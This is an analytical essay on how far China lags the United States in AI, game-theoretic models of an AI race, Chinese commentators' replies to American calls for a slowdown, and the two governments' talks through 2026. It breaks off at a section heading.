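Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into a single score. To find China's lag, it takes the best Chinese model on a given day and counts the time since an American model first outscored it. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

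In May 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this comes close to comparing the two countries. From January to May, the best open models were on average four months behind.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but worse than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

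Epoch's scores are uncertain, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. The four-month figure also favors open models, because it counts one as caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months.

Government testers have made their own estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but only on cyber tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*.

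| Who measured | What the test covers | Which models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks in one score | Best Chinese against best American, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks in one score | Best open against best closed, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | A suite of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |

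AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seems to have been catching up on cyber tasks.

Enthusiasts rate the same models more highly. In *There is no AI race*, Bertrand (2026) called DeepSeek V4 competitive with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on most benchmarks, in the same month that CAISI put it eight months behind. Bertrand much prefers China's approach to AI to America's, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants America to win. Neither is neutral, but CAISI ran its own tests.

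Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made a bolder claim in July, prompted by Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K3. The case for it is largely commercial, since a company may prefer a model that performs near the frontier, costs 40 percent less and runs on the company's own computers, even if a better one exists. In August, however, CAISI and AISI published a joint test of Kimi K3's ability to attack software, using 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its other estimates because it rests on this one benchmark.

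Both findings can be true because a firm that wants a cheap coding assistant and a government that fears cyberattacks care about different abilities. A model that is behind can still be unsafe. Kimi K3, for example, helped the testers with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

The real gap is probably wider than Epoch's four months. Epoch itself gives two reasons: open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and American companies don't always release their best models. The analysis in *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. (There is a possible error in the other direction, because people who run private tests may reach Chinese models through outside hosts that make them perform worse.)

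The difference in computing power is much larger. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, measured by performance, and China's at 15 percent. That fivefold advantage had given America a lead of well under a year. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, but some have also used smuggled ones. Axios notes that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and others of distilling its models on an industrial scale.

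### Is China aiming at superintelligence or at factories?

In his January 2026 column, Patrick McGee argued that the two countries had made different bets on AI. American companies were investing in ever-larger models in the hope of reaching AGI, and planned to spend more than $1 trillion on data centres by 2030. Chinese companies were putting "good enough" AI into robotic arms, hospital screening and quality control, where it could bring returns sooner. He thought America's lead in models might have shrunk to weeks, while China's lead in applying AI to industry was "measured in years, possibly decades".

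His best evidence is that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed 34,000. But a robot that repeats the same weld may use no modern AI, so the figure is better evidence of China's strength in manufacturing than in AI. It also shows that China has many machines that better AI could improve.

McGee also wrote that AGI seemed to get a year further away every year. That claim looked more reasonable in January than it did by autumn, after Claude Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, but his warning about the American economy doesn't depend on it. He quotes Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls that economy "increasingly a highly leveraged bet on deep learning", the technique behind today's AI. Even if the bet eventually pays off, companies that borrowed expecting it to pay off soon could fail first.

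New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2026) spoke with Kyle Chan of Brookings in the podcast episode *Why China Isn't Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers*, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing in May. Douthat started from the premise that only the United States and China currently matter in shaping AI, then asked who was winning and whether they were in a race at all. A month later, Chan discussed the same subject in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. According to its summary, America is ahead in large models and agents, while China is ahead in physical AI, meaning AI that operates machines.

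The title of Douthat's episode reflects a real difference in mood but makes China sound calmer than it is. Jasmine Sun, who reported from China for *notes on AI, labor, and China*, suggests that workers there panic less partly because they already faced cutthroat competition for jobs before AI. Some of the people she met saw fully automated factories as a way to keep the economy growing as birth rates fall. Lawfare describes a growing conflict between the government's goals of spreading AI everywhere and maintaining social stability. Youth unemployment reached a record 18.9 percent in August 2025 and was still 16.9 percent the following March, which might lead the government to slow the spread of AI for reasons unrelated to the United States.

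Some Chinese laboratories are pursuing AGI too. When DeepSeek released V4, one of its researchers wrote that "AGI belongs to everyone", in a post Bertrand quotes approvingly. Sun found that AI researchers defined AGI as AI that could replace them, and that they were eager to build it. This definition should worry Thiessen more than a vaguer one would, because he fears that AI doing AI research could create an unrecoverable lead.

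A researcher's ambition doesn't establish what the country plans to do, and with 15 percent of the world's computing, China may have little choice but to concentrate on applications. Its priorities could change if it got more chips, or if American companies showed that superintelligence was within reach. So McGee is right that most of the Chinese effort was going into applications, but it would be risky to base policy on the assumption that this will continue.

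It's also unclear what would count as winning, since AI has no finish line. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and prefers to talk about winning "the AI future". Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. He wants America to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and get companies to use the models they already have. On this view, the two countries are competing both to develop AI and to build the industrial capacity to use it, with America ahead in the first and China in the second.

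### The stag hunt

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong, who both teach philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, reject the metaphor altogether. They argue that players in a race compete for something only one of them can have. Two countries can use the same AI model at the same time. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, for example, although OpenAI chose to block Chinese users from its own.

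AI has been compared to a *stag hunt*, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to go after the stag should join them. If he expects them to chase rabbits, he should chase one too, because otherwise he will go hungry. Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that no hunter can do better by changing his own choice while the others keep to theirs. The hunters would all prefer the stag, but they may get stuck with rabbits because they don't trust one another.

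For Babic and Wong, the stag is partly the profit from developing AI commercially together. It also includes avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as a government overestimating the threat from its rival and starting a spiral of escalation.

The weakness in their argument is that two countries can't both be ahead, even if they share a model. If Washington wants AI in order to be stronger than Beijing, only one of them can get what it wants. Whether they are in a stag hunt depends on how much each country gains from each outcome, and we can't infer those gains from the fact that software is easy to copy.

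### A worked example

Suppose each country can either restrain its most dangerous AI work or race ahead with it. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the other country restrains itself. Then:

- Restraint is worth 4p on average, because it pays 4 if the other side does the same and nothing if it doesn't.
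- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p.

Restraint is the better choice when 4p is more than 2 + p, which means p, the chance that the other government holds back, must be above 2/3. A government that puts that chance at 80 percent should hold back, because restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it should race, though it would still prefer that both governments held back.

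Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. The expected value of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Trust can't solve this problem, because even a government certain of the other side's good faith would do better to race and get 5 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Inspections might make restraint the better choice again. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats, and a country caught cheating loses enough trade and computing power to end up with 2. Racing alone then yields 3.5 on average, and restraint is better when p is above 0.8.

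| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Restraint alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing alone | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| When restraint is better | p above 2/3 | Never | p above 0.8 |

The inspectors have to catch more than a third of cheats. Below that, a government still gets more by cheating on a trusting partner than the 4 it gets by keeping the agreement. Even if inspectors catch half, each government has to be fairly confident that the other will keep the agreement. Inspections can also increase that confidence, because each side knows that the other has less to gain by cheating.

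### Which game are they playing?

The argument for building trust assumes that the two countries are in a stag hunt. Friedman thinks both would be better off with common safeguards and that suspicion is the main obstacle, so he reasonably concentrates on raising p. But by September 2026 he thought deep collaboration would take a miracle, which implies a p far below 2/3. At that level of trust, racing is the better choice in his own game until something changes.

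Thiessen and others who make the race-to-win argument assume that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a lead in AI is permanent, a country gains so much by racing while the other holds back that the United States can't rely on any promise from Beijing. The writers who want an interest-based deal with checks, such as Brundage and Werner, are aiming for the situation in the last column of the table.

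Changes in the American lead would be the clearest evidence. Through the end of 2025, China's lag varied between four and 14 months and showed no sign of growing without limit. That fits the stag hunt better, because a prize is modest if a rival can match it within a year. If American companies began to pull away as AI took over their research, Thiessen's game would look more likely. Most of these measurements predate the acceleration that Amodei says began around the summer of 2026, so they don't really test this possibility. How observers measure the gap will also matter, because if progress speeds up, a constant six-month lag will mean a growing difference in ability.

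The answer also depends on whether a better model gives its owner power that a rival can't quickly match. If most of the benefit comes from years of work in factories and hospitals, as McGee thinks, then having the best model for six months isn't worth 5. It could be if the model enabled a cyberattack that crippled the other country's laboratories.

Roggeveen adds that the answer depends on what kind of conflict the two governments think they are in. During the Second World War, it mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first, but he suggests that coming second may have made less difference in the Cold War. A president who believes he is in a conflict like the Second World War will place a very high value on racing alone, regardless of benchmark results.

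Smaller acts of good faith, such as promptly reporting an accident, are a reason to raise p, but they are little evidence of the value of racing alone. Someone who puts that value at 5 can admit that China has behaved well so far and still refuse to slow down.

China's interest in factories doesn't settle the matter either, because the two countries may not face the same payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth 3 to China, which mostly wants better robots, but Washington thinks it is worth 5 to America. America then races whatever China does. China expects this, so it races too and gets 2 instead of 0. Both end up racing, even though China would have preferred to cooperate, as in a stag hunt. Anyone who hopes that China's modest aims will make a deal possible also has to persuade Americans that they would gain less from racing alone.

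### What two players and four payoffs leave out

Companies also make these choices. Segal reports that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A company's incentives differ from its country's because it keeps most of the profit from racing and bears only a little of the damage if something goes wrong. So restraint might be better for the United States even when every American laboratory would gain more by racing. Segal thinks China has less of this problem because the Communist Party clearly commands the country's firms.

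The model also leaves out third countries. Babic and Wong mention France, Israel, India and Saudi Arabia, which wants to become the world's third-largest AI market, and they think medium-sized powers could gain some bargaining strength by forming groups. A third country might also continue dangerous work after the United States and China had stopped, which would make mutual restraint worth less than 4. This is a limited worry at the frontier for now, because by Segal's figures the rest of the world has only about a tenth of the computing power. Douthat's premise that only two countries matter is therefore roughly right about who can build the most advanced models, but much less so about who can misuse a model that anyone can download.

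The most important omission is that an AI system nobody controls could hurt both countries, whichever of them built it. Suppose each country that races adds to this danger and lowers both countries' scores by 2. In the version where a country racing alone gets 5, it now gets 3, because it shares the danger it creates. If both race, each gets −2. A country that holds back while the other races also gets −2, because it faces the same danger.

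Restraint is then worth 4p − 2(1 − p) and racing 3p − 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that the other side holds back. Restraint is better whenever p is above zero, so it needs neither inspectors nor much trust. If the loss per racer is 1.5 instead of 2, restraint is better only when p is above one half. If the loss is less than 1, racing is always better, as before.

This means the two camps can disagree about more than China's character. Friedman and Thiessen could agree on how trustworthy Beijing is and how much a lead is worth, and still disagree about slowing down because one of them thinks loss of control would be far worse than the other does. The two governments could disagree for the same reason. The danger can restrain a president only if he believes in it, and in September 2026 Trump was still dismissing it.

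## How did Chinese and Hong Kong writers answer?

Chinese scholars and newspaper editors mostly agreed with Friedman that AI could be dangerous and that the two countries should cooperate on it. But they blamed Washington for the lack of trust, and thought Americans couldn't reasonably ask for cooperation while keeping chips from China. They worried more about hackers, terrorists and social disorder than about AI systems escaping control. They disagreed among themselves about whether China should try to win the AI race.

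### Who was writing

The Communist Party owns the People's Daily, which publishes the more combative Global Times. China Daily, another state newspaper, publishes in English for foreign readers. Editorials in these papers show which arguments the authorities are content to have published, but not whether officials believe them.

Scholars at state universities can go into more detail, and some meet American experts regularly, but they rarely criticise their own government in public. So when a scholar blames only Washington, readers can't tell whether she really thinks Beijing is blameless.

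Hong Kong's South China Morning Post prints a wider range of opinion. Its owner, Alibaba, builds AI models and needs chips to do it, which gives the company an interest in ending the export controls. (The writer of a first-person article in the South China Morning Post disclosed the ownership when quoting a manager at Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate.)

Foreigners also write for these papers. They don't speak for China, although Chinese and Hong Kong editors choose which of them to publish.

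### Xiao Qian's reply to Friedman

Xiao Qian is vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao (2025), in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, answered Friedman's March 2025 column less than a month after it appeared. She agreed that cooperation was urgent and that AI posed "existential risks", and then asked what trust would consist of. After consulting two English dictionaries, two Chinese ones and the usage of international relations, she settled on credibility, predictability and reliability. She found all three in short supply:

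- Credibility: The first Trump administration called China a "rival" in 2017, and Washington has since kept widening what it counts as national security. China sees the export controls, investment screening and blacklists as attempts to hold back its development.
- Predictability: Trump's second term had begun with abrupt changes in foreign policy and a trade war.
- Reliability: AI systems still make things up, and nobody can fully see how they reach their answers.

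This use of "trust" is more careful than Friedman's because it separates trust between governments from trust in machines. Mundie's referee wouldn't make the White House more predictable, even if it made an AI system more reliable.

Xiao also explains the failure of the Geneva talks of May 2024 differently from Mark Beall, who thought America lacked leverage. She says the two delegations had come to discuss different things. The Chinese complained about trade restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules, while the Americans wanted to discuss safety and China's misuse of AI.

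She proposes that each government first set red lines around areas too sensitive for cooperation, and then resist adding to them. Outside those areas, officials and experts would compare safety policies and good practice, which would gradually build trust. She also wants an authoritative international organisation under the UN, and help for developing countries that want to use AI.

That would make it easier to start talking, but each government would probably put its most capable models and its military AI behind the red lines. The two sides might then cooperate on everything except the most dangerous systems. Friedman's plan has the opposite weakness, because he wants the same referee inside every AI system, which would leave neither government anywhere to keep a secret.

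Xiao says both countries need to adjust, but she doesn't name any Chinese policy that ought to change. She mentions Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to lead in advanced industries, only as something that fuelled American fears. She doesn't mention Chinese hacking, though Mundie told Friedman that each country had planted malicious software in the other's networks.

### From trust to shared danger

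A year later, Xiao (2026) made a case that depends much less on trust. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* stressed two dangers that neither government could want. One is that AI might let small groups or even individuals misuse biology in ways that once required an advanced state laboratory. The other is that AI makes cyberattacks easier, and a government might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

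The article is dated 13 May 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. Xiao's worry about small groups resembles Friedman's in his column about a common foe, but she is more specific about what the governments should do. She wants them to tell each other about major AI incidents, discuss how to test models, and agree on measures to reduce the risk of misunderstandings over military AI. The break-in at Hugging Face that July would have been the kind of incident to share if the victim had been Chinese.

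As evidence that cooperation is possible, she cites "Track II" dialogues, meetings at which experts from the two countries talk without representing their governments. She says many on both sides share concerns, including about loss of control. Like Mundie's and Beall's reports from similar meetings, this is stronger evidence of what the attendees think than of what their governments think.

Retired diplomats have made the same case. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, and John Allen, a retired American general, argued in Noema magazine for agreed limits on AI in war. In September 2026 Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that China and the United States "should go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends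 on Cooperation* (2026).

Xiao sounded rather different that month when Global Times asked her about Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), she says that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. A reader who knew her only from this article would see her as a critic of American motives and wouldn't guess that she had spent two years arguing for joint work on safety.

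### Do chip controls destroy the trust Americans ask for?

Three research assistants at a Fudan University centre in Shanghai wrote the most detailed Chinese account of the May summit, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They paid more attention to chips than to safety. Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing.

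According to the Fudan researchers, Chinese buyers feared that somebody might tamper with the American chips meant for their data centres or install a backdoor. Friedman's example of the artificial hip describes similar distrust in the other direction, with Americans doubting a Chinese product.

Nvidia hadn't delivered any of the chips when the researchers wrote. Trump said this was because China had chosen not to buy them and wanted to develop its own. The researchers reply that he mistook an effect for a cause, since the American conditions had put buyers off. Both explanations are probably right. The researchers themselves report that Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China's AI accelerator market in 2025, and that Beijing doesn't want to build critical computing on a foreign supply it can't control.

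They call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. That test is easy to verify, but it mainly shows what America will give up. A matching test for China might be whether its companies publish safety evaluations. Half of the leading ones had not published any.

The researchers accepted that AI could help terrorists and criminals attack power grids, disrupt finance or develop biological weapons. They approved of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan to focus the proposed talks on keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", because it gave the two governments a threat they could discuss without accusing each other. That focus also left out what the governments themselves might do with AI, and what AI might do on its own.

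At one point they read too much into the talks. They say Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer for the first time, yet they also quote Bessent saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

Chinese writers seem to be right that the controls make cooperation harder, but they tend to overstate the point. Cooperation has remained possible, since the Geneva talks and the agreement on nuclear launches both came while the controls were in force.

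### The state newspapers and Amodei's essay

The angriest replies came in September 2026, because Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a call for tighter controls on China. Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editors warned that leaving China out would make losing control of AI more likely, so they accept that this could happen.

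They particularly disliked the order of his steps. According to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, they accused him of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate with Beijing afterwards. They also objected to the chip controls, the campaign against distillation, and better security against the theft of model weights.

Amodei had written that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow the country down. Amodei could reply that a longer lead would give America time for safety work and something to bargain with. That argument is consistent, but it gives China little reason to cooperate.

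The objection to protecting model weights is much weaker. A company that secures its weights against Chinese spies also keeps them from terrorists and criminal gangs, and Chinese officials say they want those groups denied access.

China Daily's editors compared the American companies' plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. They added that "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Amodei's third step includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but he would bring China in last, after democratic countries had settled the standards.

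The state press had criticized Anthropic before. In May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, the company published a policy paper on keeping America ahead, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". In June, People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions and companies of putting up barriers to cooperation just after the two leaders had agreed to talk.

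Several Chinese critics said Anthropic's real motive was money. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, only days before it warned in June about self-improving AI. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, told Global Times that a company looks like "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, and that this raises its value. Dave Karpf and other Americans had made similar complaints. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously, which suggests that he doubted the company's motives more than the danger.

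By the end of that week, the tone had softened. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) opens with a poll of mostly chief executives at a Yale School of Management event, in which 93 percent said AI safety threats were real. It argues that no country can deal with the risks alone and calls for a common safety framework to "keep the final say in human hands". Friedman could have made the same case. But the article also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman dismissing recent American warnings as "fear-mongering". The state press seems to have objected more to Americans deciding what to do about the danger than to the idea that it exists.

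*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) goes further, reporting that Chinese experts think Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't both aim to contain China. The two groups may look much the same to a Chinese company that can't buy chips. But House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom Qi quotes on one side, said that AI companies could regulate themselves, while Amodei wants outside evaluators placed inside them. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about accidents, including ones that reach China.

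### Is "race" an American word?

Chinese writers often say that Americans invented the AI race. An article on China-US Focus, a website with backing in Hong Kong, says Trump administration documents turned a question about technology into one about national power by calling for "winning the AI race". Xiao made the same complaint in 2026. They have good evidence, since the administration put the phrase in the title of its AI Action Plan. American companies also promoted the idea of a race. Transformer quotes an essay against safety regulation in which Marc Andreessen described Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI.

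By 2017 China had its own plan to lead in AI, and Chinese writers compare the two countries' progress as eagerly as Americans do. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), which China Daily also published, calls for both countries to turn their competition into cooperation. It begins with the growing belief that China is "no longer merely catching up".

Some Chinese writers do want China to win. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares the American search for superhuman AI to a quest for divine enlightenment, and the investment boom around it to the dot-com bubble. He thinks China can win by putting specialised AI to practical use and by giving away open models, which would draw developers and poorer countries towards Chinese technology. He takes his slogan from Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside".

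Di would agree with Patrick McGee about the difference between the two countries' efforts. Di's plan would also be an obstacle to Sebastian Mallaby's deal, because Di sees downloadable models as the way for China to win, and Mallaby thinks they would help terrorists.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more cautious. He discussed superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator in *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". China Daily published it in February, seven months before attacking Amodei's plan. So a state newspaper could print an argument for going slowly when it came from a Chinese scientist and did not include chip controls.

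### The United Nations, and development as security

Chinese writers usually say the United Nations should write the rules for AI. Xiao says so in her reply to Friedman, and Thorbecke reports that Beijing was backing two UN initiatives on AI by September 2026. A good argument for this is that AI made in California or Hangzhou could hurt people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no say in what American and Chinese companies build. But the UN can be very slow, and it has no inspectors for AI.

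China is also working outside the UN. According to another article from Tsinghua CISS, it has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some people in Washington see as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Both governments seem to prefer international rules made in organisations they set up themselves.

Another common claim is that development is a form of security. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, says, "Development and security are not at odds." The manager at Ant Group went further, telling the South China Morning Post, "We govern through development, and develop through governance". He runs a model safety team at a company that uses AI for payments and health care, where regulators are strict. His approach makes sense there, because when an AI system blocks a legitimate payment, the customer complains and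 engineers can fix it. It is riskier for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

China's shortage of computing power helps explain why its officials were less alarmed than Amodei. In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan says that Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but that because they have so little computing power, they expect it to take off much later than Americans do. Beijing's rules have mostly dealt with deepfakes, political speech, harm to children and emotional dependence on chatbots.

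In an essay published the day after Amodei's, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second. Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen didn't mention human extinction. The loss of control that would most worry Chen may be the Communist Party's loss of control over society. An agreement limited to cyberattacks would suit both governments, but Chen's priorities don't include the extinction risk that an American might hope to discuss.

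### What Hong Kong's paper added

The South China Morning Post's contributors paid more attention to countries other than the United States and China. Andrew Sheng (2025), a fellow at the University of Hong Kong's Asia Global Institute, argues in *Who will win the AI contest of the century?* that every country is in the contest, because those that fail to adopt AI will be left on the margins. He hopes that poorer countries can leap ahead with open systems suited to local needs and avoid depending on a few large companies. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, who compared AI to a stag hunt, are also at the University of Hong Kong.

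In an earlier article in the paper, *Biggest threat to humanity isn't AI but US-China hostility leading to war*, Chang accepts that AI could become an existential threat but thinks a war between the United States and China is the more immediate danger. Chang also thinks their race to turn AI into weapons makes such a war more likely.

The paper's foreign contributors criticised both Washington and Beijing. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026), Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, accuses both governments of putting national advantage ahead of safety. He also makes an argument few scholars in Beijing could have published, that Beijing uses the UN to promote Chinese standards and companies and that its interests override any commitment it has made to AI safety.

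Capri wants "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and Canada to build shared safety institutions, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They could test models and agree on standards. But by his own account most of them depend heavily on American technology, so they would have little power to stop an American company that ignored them.

Thomas Greminger of GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, thinks self-preservation could bring the United States and China together. He recommends a light global compact in which countries would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, minimum safeguards and how to respond together. One of his precedents is the effort to protect the ozone layer. That example is encouraging, but companies had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it, and it's hard to say what would replace a more powerful AI model.

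The most specific proposal, in a May 2025 South China Morning Post article, was a conditional treaty that would restrict AI only when models came close to threatening the world. A network of safety institutes that included China would decide when models had reached that point. The United States and China would enforce the treaty by monitoring computing power, and this shared system would replace America's chip controls. The article's author reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI catastrophe.

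People who expect AGI in two years and people who expect it in 20 could both sign a conditional treaty, which would also offer China something it wants. It would be hard to recognise when to act, because the institutes would have to agree that a model was dangerous while two governments and several very rich companies wanted them to find it safe.

China Daily also publishes foreign writers. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, suggests joint research, incident reporting and shared "red-team" testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. None of this would require the two countries to have the same laws. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig warned much more starkly that "we do not know how to control advanced AI", in a speech that China Daily excerpted and Malaysia's The Star reprinted as *Competition alone won't secure the future of AI*. He also praised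 China's open models, which may have made China Daily more willing to publish him.

| Writer or paper | Could AI be catastrophic? | Who is to blame for the race? | What should happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | Yes, above all through cyberattacks and biology | Mostly Washington | Incident channels, expert talks and a role for the UN |
| Fudan University | Yes, mainly through misuse | Mostly Washington | Gradual talks on chips and safeguards |
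| Global Times | Yes | Washington and American AI companies | A common framework that includes China |
| Di | He treats superhuman AI as speculation | America, for chasing it | China should prevail with open, practical AI |
| Capri | Yes, including human extinction | Both governments and Silicon Valley | Middle powers should build safety institutions |
| GCSP | Yes, including human extinction | Great powers and powerful companies | A light global compact |
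| South China Morning Post | Yes, above all through loss of control | Each country's fear of falling behind | A treaty that applies once models become dangerous |

### Is Beijing trying to slow America down?

Many Americans suspect that China talks about cooperation to hold back a rival that is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat on any treaty, share this suspicion. It has some basis, since Chinese writers ask Washington to relax its chip controls, which would help Chinese companies, and ask much less of Beijing. Chan reports that those companies are trying to speed up. Even Capri, who blames America as much as China, doesn't believe Beijing's talk of safety.

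Chinese newspapers attacked Amodei when they could have used his essay to urge American companies to slow down at once. This suggests that an American slowdown was not Beijing's main aim. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that China had "already rejected" slowing down, and he used this as an argument against trusting it. But if China publicly rejected a slowdown, it's hard to see how it could have been luring America into one.

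The attacks on Amodei don't show how Beijing would view an American slowdown alone, because his proposal also included chip controls. Beijing might have been much warmer about a slowdown without them, as a sceptic would predict.

There are also signs that some of the concern about safety is real. Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to figures from Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has said that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. By December, Thorbecke thought it was getting harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor issue. But papers and speeches are easy to produce, and they don't bind the government.

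Beijing most likely wants relief from the chip controls and an equal say in the rules, and also fears some of the same attacks that Washington does. A deal based on each side's interests can work with such mixed motives. Earlier in September, researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, showed that AI tools had helped them find a way to take over a WeChat account in seconds using only an incoming call. More than a billion people use WeChat. The researchers told Tencent, the Chinese company that owns it, and Tencent's engineers quickly fixed the flaw, without either company needing to settle who was ahead in AI.

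That required very little sacrifice from Tencent. A better test of Beijing's intentions would be whether it agreed to a larger one, such as keeping its strongest models from public release. Neither Xiao nor the Fudan researchers propose this, and the researchers want any safeguards to leave "space for open innovation".

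## What did the two governments do while the columnists argued?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, to keep people in control of nuclear launches, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not agree to defend infrastructure together or to end the chip controls. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November 2026 had no published content. There is no direct evidence that a columnist caused any of this.

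### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva talks of May 2024 were the two governments' first on AI, and they ended without an agreement. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the talks focused on military uses of AI and the delegations were poorly matched. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's team included political and foreign-policy officials. This mismatch would be easier to fix than the lack of leverage that Mark Beall blamed or the conflicting agendas that Xiao Qian described, since each government could tell the other whom it was sending.

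That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't cover other weapons or the information on which a leader bases that decision. A president who launched missiles because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still have made the decision himself. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report on TAG24, notes that little further cooperation followed before 2026.

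### Beijing, May 2026

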